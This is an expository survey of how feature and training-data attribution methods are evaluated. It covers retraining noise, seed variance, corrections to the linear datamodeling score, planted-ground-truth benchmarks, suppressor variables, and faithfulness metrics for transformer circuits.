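In the original ROAR experiment, Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each altered dataset. The largest variation they report between the five is 1.52%, on Food 101. If this is a standard deviation, the average of five runs has a typical error of 1.52/√5 = 0.68 percentage points. With 90% of the pixels removed, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy among the three basic methods was 3.6 to 5.2 points, depending on the dataset, so retraining noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

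All the rankings for a dataset came from one checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained network. The five repetitions therefore measure how much the score varies for that network's rankings, but not how much it would vary if the explained network had been trained from another random seed.

Suppose a method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between explained networks and 1 point between retrainings. With one explained network and five retrainings, the typical error is √(2² + 1²/5) = 2.05 points. But the five scores differ only because of retraining, so the researcher would report an error of 1/√5 = 0.45 points. With five explained networks and one retraining for each, the typical error is √((2² + 1²)/5) = 1 point, and the researcher can estimate all of it from the spread of the five scores. Both designs need five trainings on altered images. The second also needs five explained networks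 and five sets of attributions, but Hooker and colleagues had already trained ten networks on each original dataset to measure normal accuracy.

The variation between explained networks may be small, because a ROAR score averages over thousands of images and differences between individual maps could cancel out.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Individual explanations can differ a great deal. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two deep models can predict the same label for every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. For example, suppose the first model outputs x₁, the second outputs x₁ × e^(5x₂), and both answer "yes" if the output is positive. The exponential is always positive, so the models agree on every input. At the input (1, 0), both output 1, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the first model and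 (1, 5) for the second.

Isolating this variation requires models that differ only in their random seeds. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) describes fine-tuning CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times on the same 8,000 texts. The 100 most accurate models scored between 95.4% and 96.6%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) uses the same design for several tasks. It compares explanations only on texts that all the selected models label the same way. Its explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, involves no random numbers, so any difference between the explanations comes from the models.

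The amount of variation depends on the model and on what researchers compare. For neural text classifiers, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that on average 40% to 60% of the most important units in an explanation changed with the seed. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) sorts vision models into three regimes: aligned explainability, inverted explainability and unexplainability. The training data made some regimes more likely, but in one configuration three seeds each produced a different regime.

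The most extreme result comes from a study of heat stress in corals, *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026). When only the seed changed between runs, the features selected using a network's gradients overlapped no more than random selections would. With the same initial weights and different training samples, the selections overlapped more. The initial weights therefore affected the selection more than the data did, though thirteen samples give a network very little to learn from.

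Coarser comparisons can be much more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds up attributions over regions of an image and correlates the region scores of different models. For two convolutional networks, most of these correlations hardly changed between random seeds.

Attributions can vary between training runs and still be correct. For example, if two fever alarms divide their weight differently between identical columns, their correct explanations differ too. But a score from one explained model measures only one case, no matter how many models researchers retrain for the test.

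Randomness in the explanation method itself can also change the results. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains a program to attribute a language model's outputs to the model's internal parts, and repeats this training with three seeds for each of 12 combinations of task and model. The standard deviation of its main score across seeds was at most 0.031 for nine combinations, but reached 0.426 for one. For that combination, a single run could have given a score of 2.99, almost 20% above the three-seed average of 2.50.

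### The effect of a single training example

Retraining noise is a greater problem in training data attribution, where the effects are often tiny. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how removing one training example changed the loss on one test image. To examine every such pair, they used small datasets, with 150 training and 900 test images from three classes of MNIST, and 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks both with and without each example, and kept the last five checkpoints of every network.

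They found that the effect of a training example was often smaller than its standard deviation across runs. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they also calculated a p-value, which is the probability of seeing an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. The table gives the average p-value over all pairs for a two-layer convolutional network.

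| Dataset | Different batches | Different initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three classes | 0.025 | 0.331 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.487 | 0.692 |

The effects were less certain when runs differed in their initial weights than when they differed in their batches. Larger networks were also noisier. With different batches on MNIST, the average rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when the network had a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer.

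Some of these averages are suspiciously high. If the examples had no effect, a correctly calibrated test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. An average of 0.692 suggests that the test overstates the noise. This is probably because Nguyen and colleagues calculated the spread by comparing every model trained with the example to every model trained without it, including models that started from different weights. Comparing only models with the same starting weights would remove much of that variation.

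Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods predict the average effect, and no method's average scores correlated with the retraining results. One method, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths, had an average p-value of 0.003 on MNIST, compared with 0.331 for the true effects. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident. The method's scores were repeatable but did not match the true effects.

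Most methods did better at predicting which effects would vary most between runs. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with consistent effects, though these were rare. They recommend evaluating methods on these pairs. Doing so makes the evaluation more reliable, but finding the pairs takes many retrainings, and the result applies only to examples with unusually consistent effects.

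### Why shared seeds help

Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, both with and without a certain training example. If r is the correlation between the two losses when both runs use the same seed, the variance of their difference is

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

If the two runs in a pair use unrelated seeds, the correlation r between their results is 0. If the standard deviation s of a single run's result is 0.1, the difference between the two runs then has a standard deviation of √0.02 = 0.14, which would hide an effect of 0.02. If sharing seeds raises r to 0.99, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.014. This makes the variance 100 times smaller, so 50 pairs with shared seeds give as precise an estimate as 5,000 pairs with unrelated seeds.

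Li and colleagues used shared seeds to test their LoRIF method on GPT2-small. They chose 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random before computing any attributions. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs.

Runs with the same seed had the same initial weights and the same order of examples, and dropout was off. Li and colleagues also left a gap where the removed sequence had been, so that batch had seven sequences instead of eight. Closing the gap would have moved every later sequence forward and changed many later batches.

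Li and colleagues averaged each effect over the 50 seeds, and averaged the attributions over the 50 models trained on all the data. The rank correlation between the two was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. These results are much better than the leave-one-out results of Deng and colleagues, where no method beat chance on neural networks. Noise in the retrained outputs may have caused part of that failure, but the models and training data also differ. Li and colleagues' confidence intervals for the two methods do not overlap, but they account only for the choice of queries, not for the choice of the 50 sequences or 50 seeds.

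Using the same seed for both runs helps less when the runs soon diverge. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed up to a quarter of the data and kept the remaining examples in the same order, but the batches no longer contained the same examples. An evaluator can check how much matching seeds helps by calculating the spread of the differences between runs twice, once with the runs paired by seed and once with the pairs shuffled.

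### How noise shrinks a correlation

Retraining noise also lowers the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and Vary and colleagues worked out by how much.

Let F(S) be the average output of models trained on subset S over all possible seeds. Suppose F has variance V across subsets and a single run adds noise with variance λV, so λ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. Averaging R runs with different seeds reduces the noise variance to λV/R, so the total variance of the averaged outputs is V(1 + λ/R).

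If the noise is unrelated to the predictions, it does not change their covariance with the outputs. The observed correlation is then

Cov(g, F) / (sd(g) × √(V(1 + λ/R))) = ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

where sd(g) is the standard deviation of the predictions and ρ is the correlation without noise. Retraining on more subsets does not remove this loss, because the formula contains only the number of seeds for each subset.

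Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three tasks, taking the median over the queries in each. From these medians we can calculate the percentage of the true correlation that remains.

| Task and model | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 47.5 | 77.0 | 92.4 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 84.8 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 91.7 | 98.2 | 99.5 |

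On CIFAR-10, keeping 95% of the correlation would take 32 seeds for each subset. The noise is probably lower on the two text tasks because the language models start from the same pretrained weights every time, while the image classifier starts from random ones.

The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves, but the LDS uses Spearman's rank correlation. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, Spearman's correlation equals (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2), where ρ is Pearson's correlation, so a Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48. The approximation worked well in the 220 settings that Vary and colleagues checked.

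### Correcting for noise and for too few subsets

Averaging more seeds is a slow way to solve the problem, because with a fixed number of runs it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it:

1. Train at least two models on each subset, with different seeds.
2. Calculate the variance between seeds within each subset, and average it over all the subsets. This is the noise variance of one run.
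3. Divide it by the number of seeds, and subtract the result from the variance of the subset averages. What remains is an estimate of V.
4. Recalculate the correlation with this smaller variance.

For example, suppose the averages of two seeds have a variance of 2.5 and the noise variance is 3. The estimate of V is 2.5 − 3/2 = 1. An observed correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.30 × √(2.5/1) = 0.47.

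Two seeds give little information about the noise in one subset, but all the subsets contribute to a single estimate. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds left less bias than plain averaging with 20. According to the theoretical analysis, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with plain averaging and four times as many with the correction.

The correction becomes unstable when noise makes up nearly all the variance, because the estimate of V can be close to zero or negative. Vary and colleagues therefore never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance in their experiments. This floor can leave some of the loss uncorrected for the noisiest queries.

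Another bias comes from the number of subsets. Kendall's correlation, τ, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With M subsets, Spearman's correlation is off by an average of

3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1)

where ρ now stands for the true Spearman correlation. Suppose ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33, which go together in normally distributed data. With four subsets the bias is 3 × (0.33 − 0.48)/5 = −0.09, and with 100 subsets it is −0.004. Averaging over thousands of queries reduces random error but leaves this bias unchanged.

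Vary and colleagues remove it by combining the two sample correlations as ((M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall)/(M − 2). For TRAK on CIFAR-10, this reduced the typical error to 3.2% with only four subsets, relative to the result with 300. With 32 subsets, it was as accurate as the ordinary calculation with 96. These figures are for an average over 2,000 queries. For a single query, four subsets can produce only 11 different values of Spearman's correlation, so the score would mean very little.

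### When noise changes the ranking

For a single query, noise in the retrained outputs shrinks every method's expected correlation by the same factor. With one seed on CIFAR-10, methods with true correlations of 0.40 and 0.30 would score 0.19 and 0.14. The expected order stays the same, but the gap is half as large, so the random choice of subsets can more easily reverse the measured order.

Averaging correlations over queries can rank explanation methods in the wrong order, even with unlimited subsets, because some queries are noisier than others. For example, if one query has no noise and another has λ = 8, using one seed leaves the first query's correlation unchanged but shrinks the second's to a third of its noise-free value.

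| Method | True correlation, quiet query | True correlation, noisy query | True average | Average with one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Method A is better on average, but method B gets the higher score. Correcting each query separately would restore the right order.

Noise can also make a method look more accurate than it is if the noise is related to the method's predictions. If researchers compute attributions from a model and then retrain it with the same seed, the method may correctly predict effects of that seed that would not appear in runs with other seeds. Vary and colleagues' correction requires the seeds used for attribution to be independent of those used for retraining.

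Noise can raise or lower a ROAR score, which is an average accuracy, but it doesn't systematically shrink the score as it does with LDS. ROAR also retrains separate networks on each attribution method's altered images, so the errors differ between methods and can reverse the order of methods with close scores. An LDS comparison uses the same retrained models for every method.

Published scores are hard to compare when they use different numbers of seeds. Vary and colleagues cite the TRAK paper as an example with five seeds for each subset, and other researchers use more. On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score 0.39 with five seeds. A worse method, with a true correlation of 0.45, would score higher, at 0.42, with 20 seeds.

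Vary and colleagues can estimate the five-seed score from two seeds to compare a new result with an older one, which takes 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings than running all five. Readers who know λ can convert the scores in older papers themselves, but only for the same model, data and subset size.

### Averaging attributions over several models

An attribution calculated from one trained model reflects that model's seed, and some methods add randomness of their own, such as TRAK's random projections. If c is the ratio of this noise to the signal in the predictions, averaging the attributions from E models gives approximately

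ρ / √(1 + c/E)

Suppose method A has a true correlation of 0.50 and c = 3, while method B has a true correlation of 0.40 and c = 0.2. With one model each, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.37. With ten models each, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.40. Both scores rise with more models, so a comparison is fair only if both methods use the same number, and even then the winner can depend on that number.

Vary and colleagues use this formula to predict the scores of large ensembles from small ones. Their predictions from two models, or five for the noisiest version of TRAK on CIFAR-10, were within 0.008 of the measured scores.

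Averaging raises the LDS because the target is an average over seeds, but it does not necessarily explain any one model better. The same is true of feature attributions. If one fever alarm has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.2 and 0.8, the average attribution is (0.45, 0.55), which is wrong for both. An attribution from its own alarm alone would be more useful to a hospital that wants to know which column that alarm depends on.

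### Can the distribution over runs be the target?

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose that attribution should also explain the variation between runs. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs from models trained with the example and the distribution from models trained without it.

Removing a training example can change the distribution of outputs across runs in several ways. Suppose every run with the example gives an output of 5, while half the runs without it give 3 and half give 7. The average is 5 either way, so the mean influence is 0, but removing the example raises the variance from 0 to 4. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 2.

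In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A different point ranked first by mean influence. They also identified MNIST images that mainly affect the variance, and confirmed the predicted changes by retraining. An engineer could use such results to find training examples that make a model less repeatable.

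Instead of retraining for every removal, researchers can train several models on the full data and calculate how each model's outputs would have changed if an example had counted for less during training. Adding these changes to the original outputs gives an approximate sample from the distribution of outputs that retraining without the example would produce. Under certain assumptions, influence functions provably approximate the result of this calculation after long training, even if the loss has many minima. This justifies influence functions in deep networks without relying on the single minimum assumed in the usual derivation.

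The distribution of results across training runs describes what a training procedure tends to produce. This is useful to someone about to train a new model, but it may not explain the model already in use. Suppose 50% of models trained with a certain book can recite a passage from it, and so can 40% of models trained without the book, because the passage is quoted elsewhere. The model in use recites the passage, and the book's author asks whether it would have done so without her book.

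Based on the two percentages alone, the probability that the book made the difference in her case could be anything from 20% to 100%. If the 40% of seeds that work without the book all work with it too, only 10 of every 50 reciting models needed the book, which gives 20%. If those seeds all fail when the book is included, every reciting model needed it, which gives 100%. Only runs that share a seed can narrow this range.

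*MAGIC* splits the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts, the squared difference between the prediction and the average output across runs, and the variance of the output between runs. A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. *MAGIC* removes the variance by fixing the seed.

This answers the author's question if "the same run without her book" is well defined. Removing the book means either leaving a gap in the batch, as Li and colleagues did, or moving the later examples forward. If training amplifies small differences, the two choices could give different answers, and neither would be clearly right. The smooth training that *MAGIC* requires reduces this problem. The method also needs the original seed and training procedure, which an author outside the company would not normally have.

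With that access, predicting single runs is more flexible than predicting the average over runs. *MAGIC* points out that single-run predictions can be averaged over many seeds to predict average behaviour, but an average cannot show what would have happened in one run.

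## Do planted answers give a firmer ground truth?

When nobody knows which features matter, researchers can approximate the answer by removing features and retraining. They can also build a dataset or a model in which they choose the features that matter, then score attribution methods by how well they find those features.

### Fixing the function or planting in the data

One way to know the answer is to write the model by hand. The fever alarm, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, is an example and needs no training. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) describes earlier work that used classifiers made of written rules. Such classifiers give full control over the decision, but they can only test attribution methods that work from inputs and outputs, because rules have no learned weights to trace a signal through. *AttributionLab*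 (2023) argues that a fully synthetic setting guarantees a valid evaluation, but concedes that such settings may look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

Knowing the function does not always determine the correct attribution, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still divide the credit differently. But any credit given to a feature the model never uses is wrong.

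The alternative is to plant the answer in the data and train an ordinary network, as Hooker and colleagues did with their 16-feature toy data. This is closer to normal practice, but the researcher knows only which features predict the label, and the network may use others.

### When the model uses another cue

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised this objection for graph networks, which take nodes and links as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Suppose researchers attach a "house", a square with a triangle on top, to half of a set of random graphs and train a network to detect it. The planted answer is the whole house. If triangles occur nowhere else in the data, the network could detect the house from the triangle alone. An attribution that highlighted just the triangle would then correctly show what the network uses,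 but it would score lower for missing the square.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a network may predict poorly and rely on an entirely different rationale from the planted one, and that trivial baselines, such as picking a random node or link, can recover some planted answers. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists synthetic data generation as one of three common sources of pitfalls.

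The problem also occurs with images. In a dataset that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2020, the background behind each dog or bird perfectly matched the label. They found that a model was accurate when given only the background, and concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate when given only the animal. An attribution that highlighted the animal could therefore have been correct.

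*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) supports using planted answers to rank explanation methods. It scored methods on three graph datasets, both against planted answers and by testing whether the highlighted part was necessary and sufficient, and the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. The correlation would not reveal an error that lowered every method's score equally.

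As a control, *GInX-Eval* (2023) scores the planted answer as if it were an explanation, alongside a random explanation and an inverted one that gives each link 1 minus its planted importance. If the planted answer does not score higher than both, either it is wrong about the network or the test is faulty.

### Forcing a model to use a watermark

Zhou and colleagues' own solution is to make the other cues useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability r and otherwise switched it. They then altered the images that had ended up with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most

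max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the bird gives no information about the label, so the limit is 50%. A model could exceed the limit by luck, but exceeding it by a wide margin is very unlikely even on a small test set. With 200 test images, the probability of getting at least 190 right by guessing is about 1 in 10⁴⁴.

The planted region must include every place where a cue could be missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model might classify an image as negative because the top is empty, and an attribution that highlighted the empty strip would be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to either strip as correct for every image.

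They trained 100 networks, each with a random pair of species and one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. For the 70 networks with a test accuracy above 95%, they measured the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell in the altered region. This share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would score 40%. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the cue.

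The accuracy bound proves that a model uses the watermark, but not that it uses nothing else. Suppose a network's score is 4w + b, where w is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, and b depends on the bird and lies between −1 and 1. The sign of the score always matches the watermark, so accuracy is 100%. But b can account for up to a fifth of the attribution, and a faithful method would report this. Zhou and colleagues argue that such influences are small because the networks make few errors, but influences too weak to change the answer do not affect accuracy. Attributing 80% to the watermark could therefore be correct, and a shortfall from 100% does not by itself measure a method's error.

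They also varied r, so that the bird became partly informative. With r = 0.8, a model could reach 80% accuracy from the bird, 100% from the watermark, and 50% with neither. The Shapley value of the watermark for accuracy is then ½ × [(100 − 50) + (100 − 80)] = 35 points, and that of the bird is ½ × [(80 − 50) + (100 − 100)] = 15 points. The watermark should therefore get 70% of the credit, or more if the model cannot get all the information from the bird. SHAP's share for the watermark fell as r rose, as it should, but its shares for the other alterations did not follow this pattern.

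The result was more extreme for text. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. But the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. That is far too little for weak influences from other words to be a likely explanation.

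Rationale models, which select some words from a review and classify it from those alone, passed the same test, finding the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review, and every article in the other half was the same randomly chosen word. One rationale model then selected many of the uninformative articles too.

### Birds with removable parts

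Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) use interventions instead of the accuracy bound in *FunnyBirds*. They rendered cartoon birds with five removable parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of shapes and colours as species, then trained networks on 50,000 images and tested explanations on 500.

Half of the training images showed birds with randomly selected parts removed, and the networks were trained to treat every species that fitted the remaining parts as equally likely. A bird without a beak therefore resembled images the networks had been trained on. The renderer showed whatever was behind the beak, so no one had to choose what to fill the gap with.

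The benchmark uses both kinds of ground truth. For one score, Hesse and colleagues worked out from the data which sets of parts are enough to identify each species. Suppose the wings alone identify one species, and so do the beak and tail together. An explanation that highlights the wings gets full marks, even if the network used the beak and tail. Faber and colleagues' objection therefore applies to this score.

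Hesse and colleagues also compared attributions with the network's own responses. They removed one part at a time, recorded how far the raw score for the species fell, and correlated these falls with the attribution each part received. They published the result on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation. The table converts it back to an ordinary rank correlation for two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. RISE, in the second row, hides random areas of the image many times and combines the effects.

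| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Retraining noise seems too small to explain the larger differences. In six comparisons between networks trained with different seeds, the correlation changed by at most about 0.06.

All these correlations are modest, and Hesse and colleagues offer two explanations. The methods may estimate the relative importance of parts poorly, or a single score for each part may be too simple a description of the network. Removing one part at a time can also understate the importance of redundant parts. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

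They also removed background objects one at a time. For the three networks in the table, at least 99% of these objects were unimportant, meaning their removal lowered the raw score by less than 5%. This test complements an accuracy bound because it checks whether the network depends on anything outside the planted features. However, the test covers only what the researchers thought to remove, and it would miss an effect that appears only when several objects are absent.

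### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and then into time series by tracing each outline and recording its distance from a central point. In both cases they removed a part from the original bird and measured how the trained model's output changed.

For tabular data, they trained a network on three features between 0 and 1. The label was positive if

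0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

Here an intervention lowers one feature by 0.01, and the ground truth is the resulting fall in the network's output. The ground truth comes from the trained network rather than the formula, so the network does not need to be accurate. This matters most for the time series, where the classifier's F1 score was only 0.63.

The table shows how closely each method's attributions matched the ground truth. Both are scaled to sum to 1, and the score is the sum of the smaller of the two values at each position, so a perfect match scores 1.

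| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |

The gradient's near-perfect score on tabular data is largely a result of the intervention. Lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the gradient, so the ground truth is almost the same as the gradient. Integrated Gradients used a baseline of 0, so it measured each feature's contribution to the difference in output between that baseline and the input, rather than the effect of a small decrease.

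The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose the network's output were the weighted sum itself, and the input were (1, 0.5, 0.5). The sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by 0.01 hardly changes the sum, and the ground truth would give the three features about 1%, 66% and 33% of the credit. Compared with a baseline of 0, however, x₁ contributes 0.5 of a total of 0.77, so Integrated Gradients would give 65%, 23% and 12%. Each answer is correct for its own question, but the benchmark scores only the first as correct. So even when the model is fully known, someone still has to choose a baseline, and other tests differ on that choice too.

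The choice of score also changed the result for silhouettes. LIME came last in the table but first, at 0.932, on a score that measures how well a method separates important points from randomly chosen ones. The gradient got 0.500, no better than chance. LIME divided the images into segments that kept the bird apart from the background, so it could find the bird without identifying which parts mattered.

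### A feature that helps but predicts nothing

All these benchmarks need a definition of an important feature, and a suppressor variable shows how definitions can conflict. Suppose a hospital measures skin temperature, which depends on both fever and the warmth of the room. Let z be 1 for a patient with a fever and −1 for one without, and let n be 1 in a warm room and −1 in a cold one. All four combinations are equally likely. The skin reading is x₁ = z + n, and a second sensor records the room, x₂ = n. The best linear model is

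f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = z

It is right about every patient. The room temperature alone doesn't indicate who has a fever, but without it the skin reading is ambiguous, because a reading of 0 could mean a fever in a cold room or no fever in a warm one.

| Features available | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| skin reading | 75% |
| room temperature | 50% |
| both | 100% |

The gradient is (1, −1). For a feverish patient in a warm room, the input is (2, 1), and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (2, −1). Retraining without the room temperature lowers accuracy by 25 points, so a retraining test would also count it as important. Even Shapley values with conditional expectations sometimes give credit to the room temperature. For example, the input for a feverish patient in a cold room is (0, −1), and neither value is informative alone, so each gets half the credit.

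Wilming, Haufe and colleagues consider such credit an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) accepts that suppressors can significantly reduce a model's error, but argues that people usually read an explanation as information about the world. It therefore proposes a definition based on the data, which researchers can also use to build test datasets with known answers. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) states that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Under this definition, the room temperature should score 0.

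The practical case for the definition is strong. A doctor who saw a large score for room temperature might conclude that cold rooms cause fevers. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that explanations may suggest changing a suppressor, which can have no effect on the target in the real world. It also argues that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, does not necessarily mean the model uses it for prediction, because the model may only be removing the attribute's effect from other features.

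Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the opposite position. They distinguish ground truth about the process that produced the data from ground truth about the model, and choose the latter, even when the model relies on correlations that people would not want it to use. An engineer needs ground truth about the model to trace faults. If the room sensor broke and always reported −1, the alarm would output 1 for a healthy patient in a warm room, which is a false alarm, and an explanation that gave the sensor no credit would hide the cause. An auditor may also need ground truth about the model. If changing only an applicant's recorded sex changes the score, the model uses that attribute in the ordinary sense, whatever its purpose in the formula.

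The association requirement has a further problem as a test of faithfulness, because whether a feature is associated with the label depends only on the data. A control ranking that sorted features by their correlation with the label could therefore score well without access to the model. It would give room temperature a score of 0 whether the model subtracted it, added it or ignored it. Crediting a suppressor that the model uses is faithful to the model, and the mistake is to read that credit as a sign that room temperature is associated with fever. Wilming, Haufe and colleagues are right that many users will make this mistake, which is a good reason to report each feature's association with the label separately.

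Suppressors also complicate one of Zhou and colleagues' requirements, that attributions should give features independent of the label less credit as accuracy rises. Their reason is that relying on such features harms performance. This is true of their example, a white border added to randomly chosen images, but not of the room temperature, which is also independent of the label.

### Do the rankings carry over to natural data?

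Hesse and colleagues think their findings appear to transfer well. Their main evidence is agreement with earlier work, including a study in which people judged the similarities found by one type of network to be unreasonable. They also tried real photographs as backgrounds and textured bird parts, and report that this hardly changed the results. But the earlier results may share the faults of the tests that produced them, and one of the new findings conflicts with them: ignoring the sign of Integrated Gradients slightly worsened its average score, whereas it had done better without the sign in tests on individual pixels.

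The rankings change even within these benchmarks. In the FunnyBirds table, Grad-CAM had the highest correlation for VGG16 but came third of four for ResNet-50 on the same images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' results also varied greatly between kinds of data, although the interventions differed too. They recommend that synthetic tests complement rather than replace evaluations in real applications.

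*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reports that some explanation methods for graph networks do well on synthetic graphs with clear answers but are brittle on real data. It also cites results in which existing methods struggled to beat a random selection of links on some datasets. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* found that methods failed when the planted answer was large, which suggests that success with a small motif is a poor guide to how well a method will explain models that combine evidence from many places.

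Data that is more natural but still has known answers can narrow the gap. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) provides 50,000 small molecules and seven tasks, with an explanation for each label. In some cases the correct explanation is a specific part of the molecule, and in others every part is equally important, so a method that always highlights something scores lower. The molecules are more varied than random graphs with a house-shaped pattern attached, but a network could still learn a different rule from the one behind the provided explanations.

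No benchmark can fully establish that its rankings of explanation methods on planted data also hold on natural data, because researchers can check the rankings there only against other approximate tests. A failure on planted data is easier to interpret than a success. If a method misses a watermark that a network demonstrably depends on, an engineer has little reason to trust it to find a similar artefact in a harder setting.

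Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a trial run before using an explanation method on a real model. A hospital with an X-ray model could plant a watermark in its own images, reassign the labels, train a network of the same design and check whether the method finds the watermark. The images and network design would be close to those in use, though a network trained to depend on one cue may be easier to explain than one that combines many. The hospital should also test faint watermarks, because people most need help finding the ones they can't see, and SHAP detected watermarks better in Zhou and colleagues' experiments when they were more visible.

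## Do tests of circuits and learned features have the same weaknesses?

The tests so far concern explanations based on inputs and training data. Other explanations describe the computation inside the network, usually a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word's numbers separately. Researchers call the numbers that pass between these parts activations.

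A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that supposedly performs a particular task. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that rewrites the activations at one point in the network as a combination of a few learned features from a set of tens of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept.

Most tests of circuits and autoencoders change activations inside the model being explained, without retraining it. This avoids retraining noise, and no new model can learn to use information the original ignored or infer the answer from which parts are missing. But these tests still have problems with replacement values, redundancy and misleading scores.

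### Switching off the rest of the network

A good language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2. They tested it by ablation, which means overwriting activations to delete information. They ablated the heads outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived:

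faithfulness = [F(right name) − F(wrong name)] / [M(right name) − M(wrong name)]

Here M is the full model's raw score for a name, and F is the score after the ablation. The result was 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. The original test replaced activations with their average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. The score fell when they used activations from just one such sentence, and also when they ignored the word positions that the circuit specifies. It rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. When they ablated connections and took the specified positions into account, which they consider the best match to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. A circuit scores over 100% if it favours the right name more strongly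 than the full model does, which can happen when it leaves out parts that favour the wrong name.

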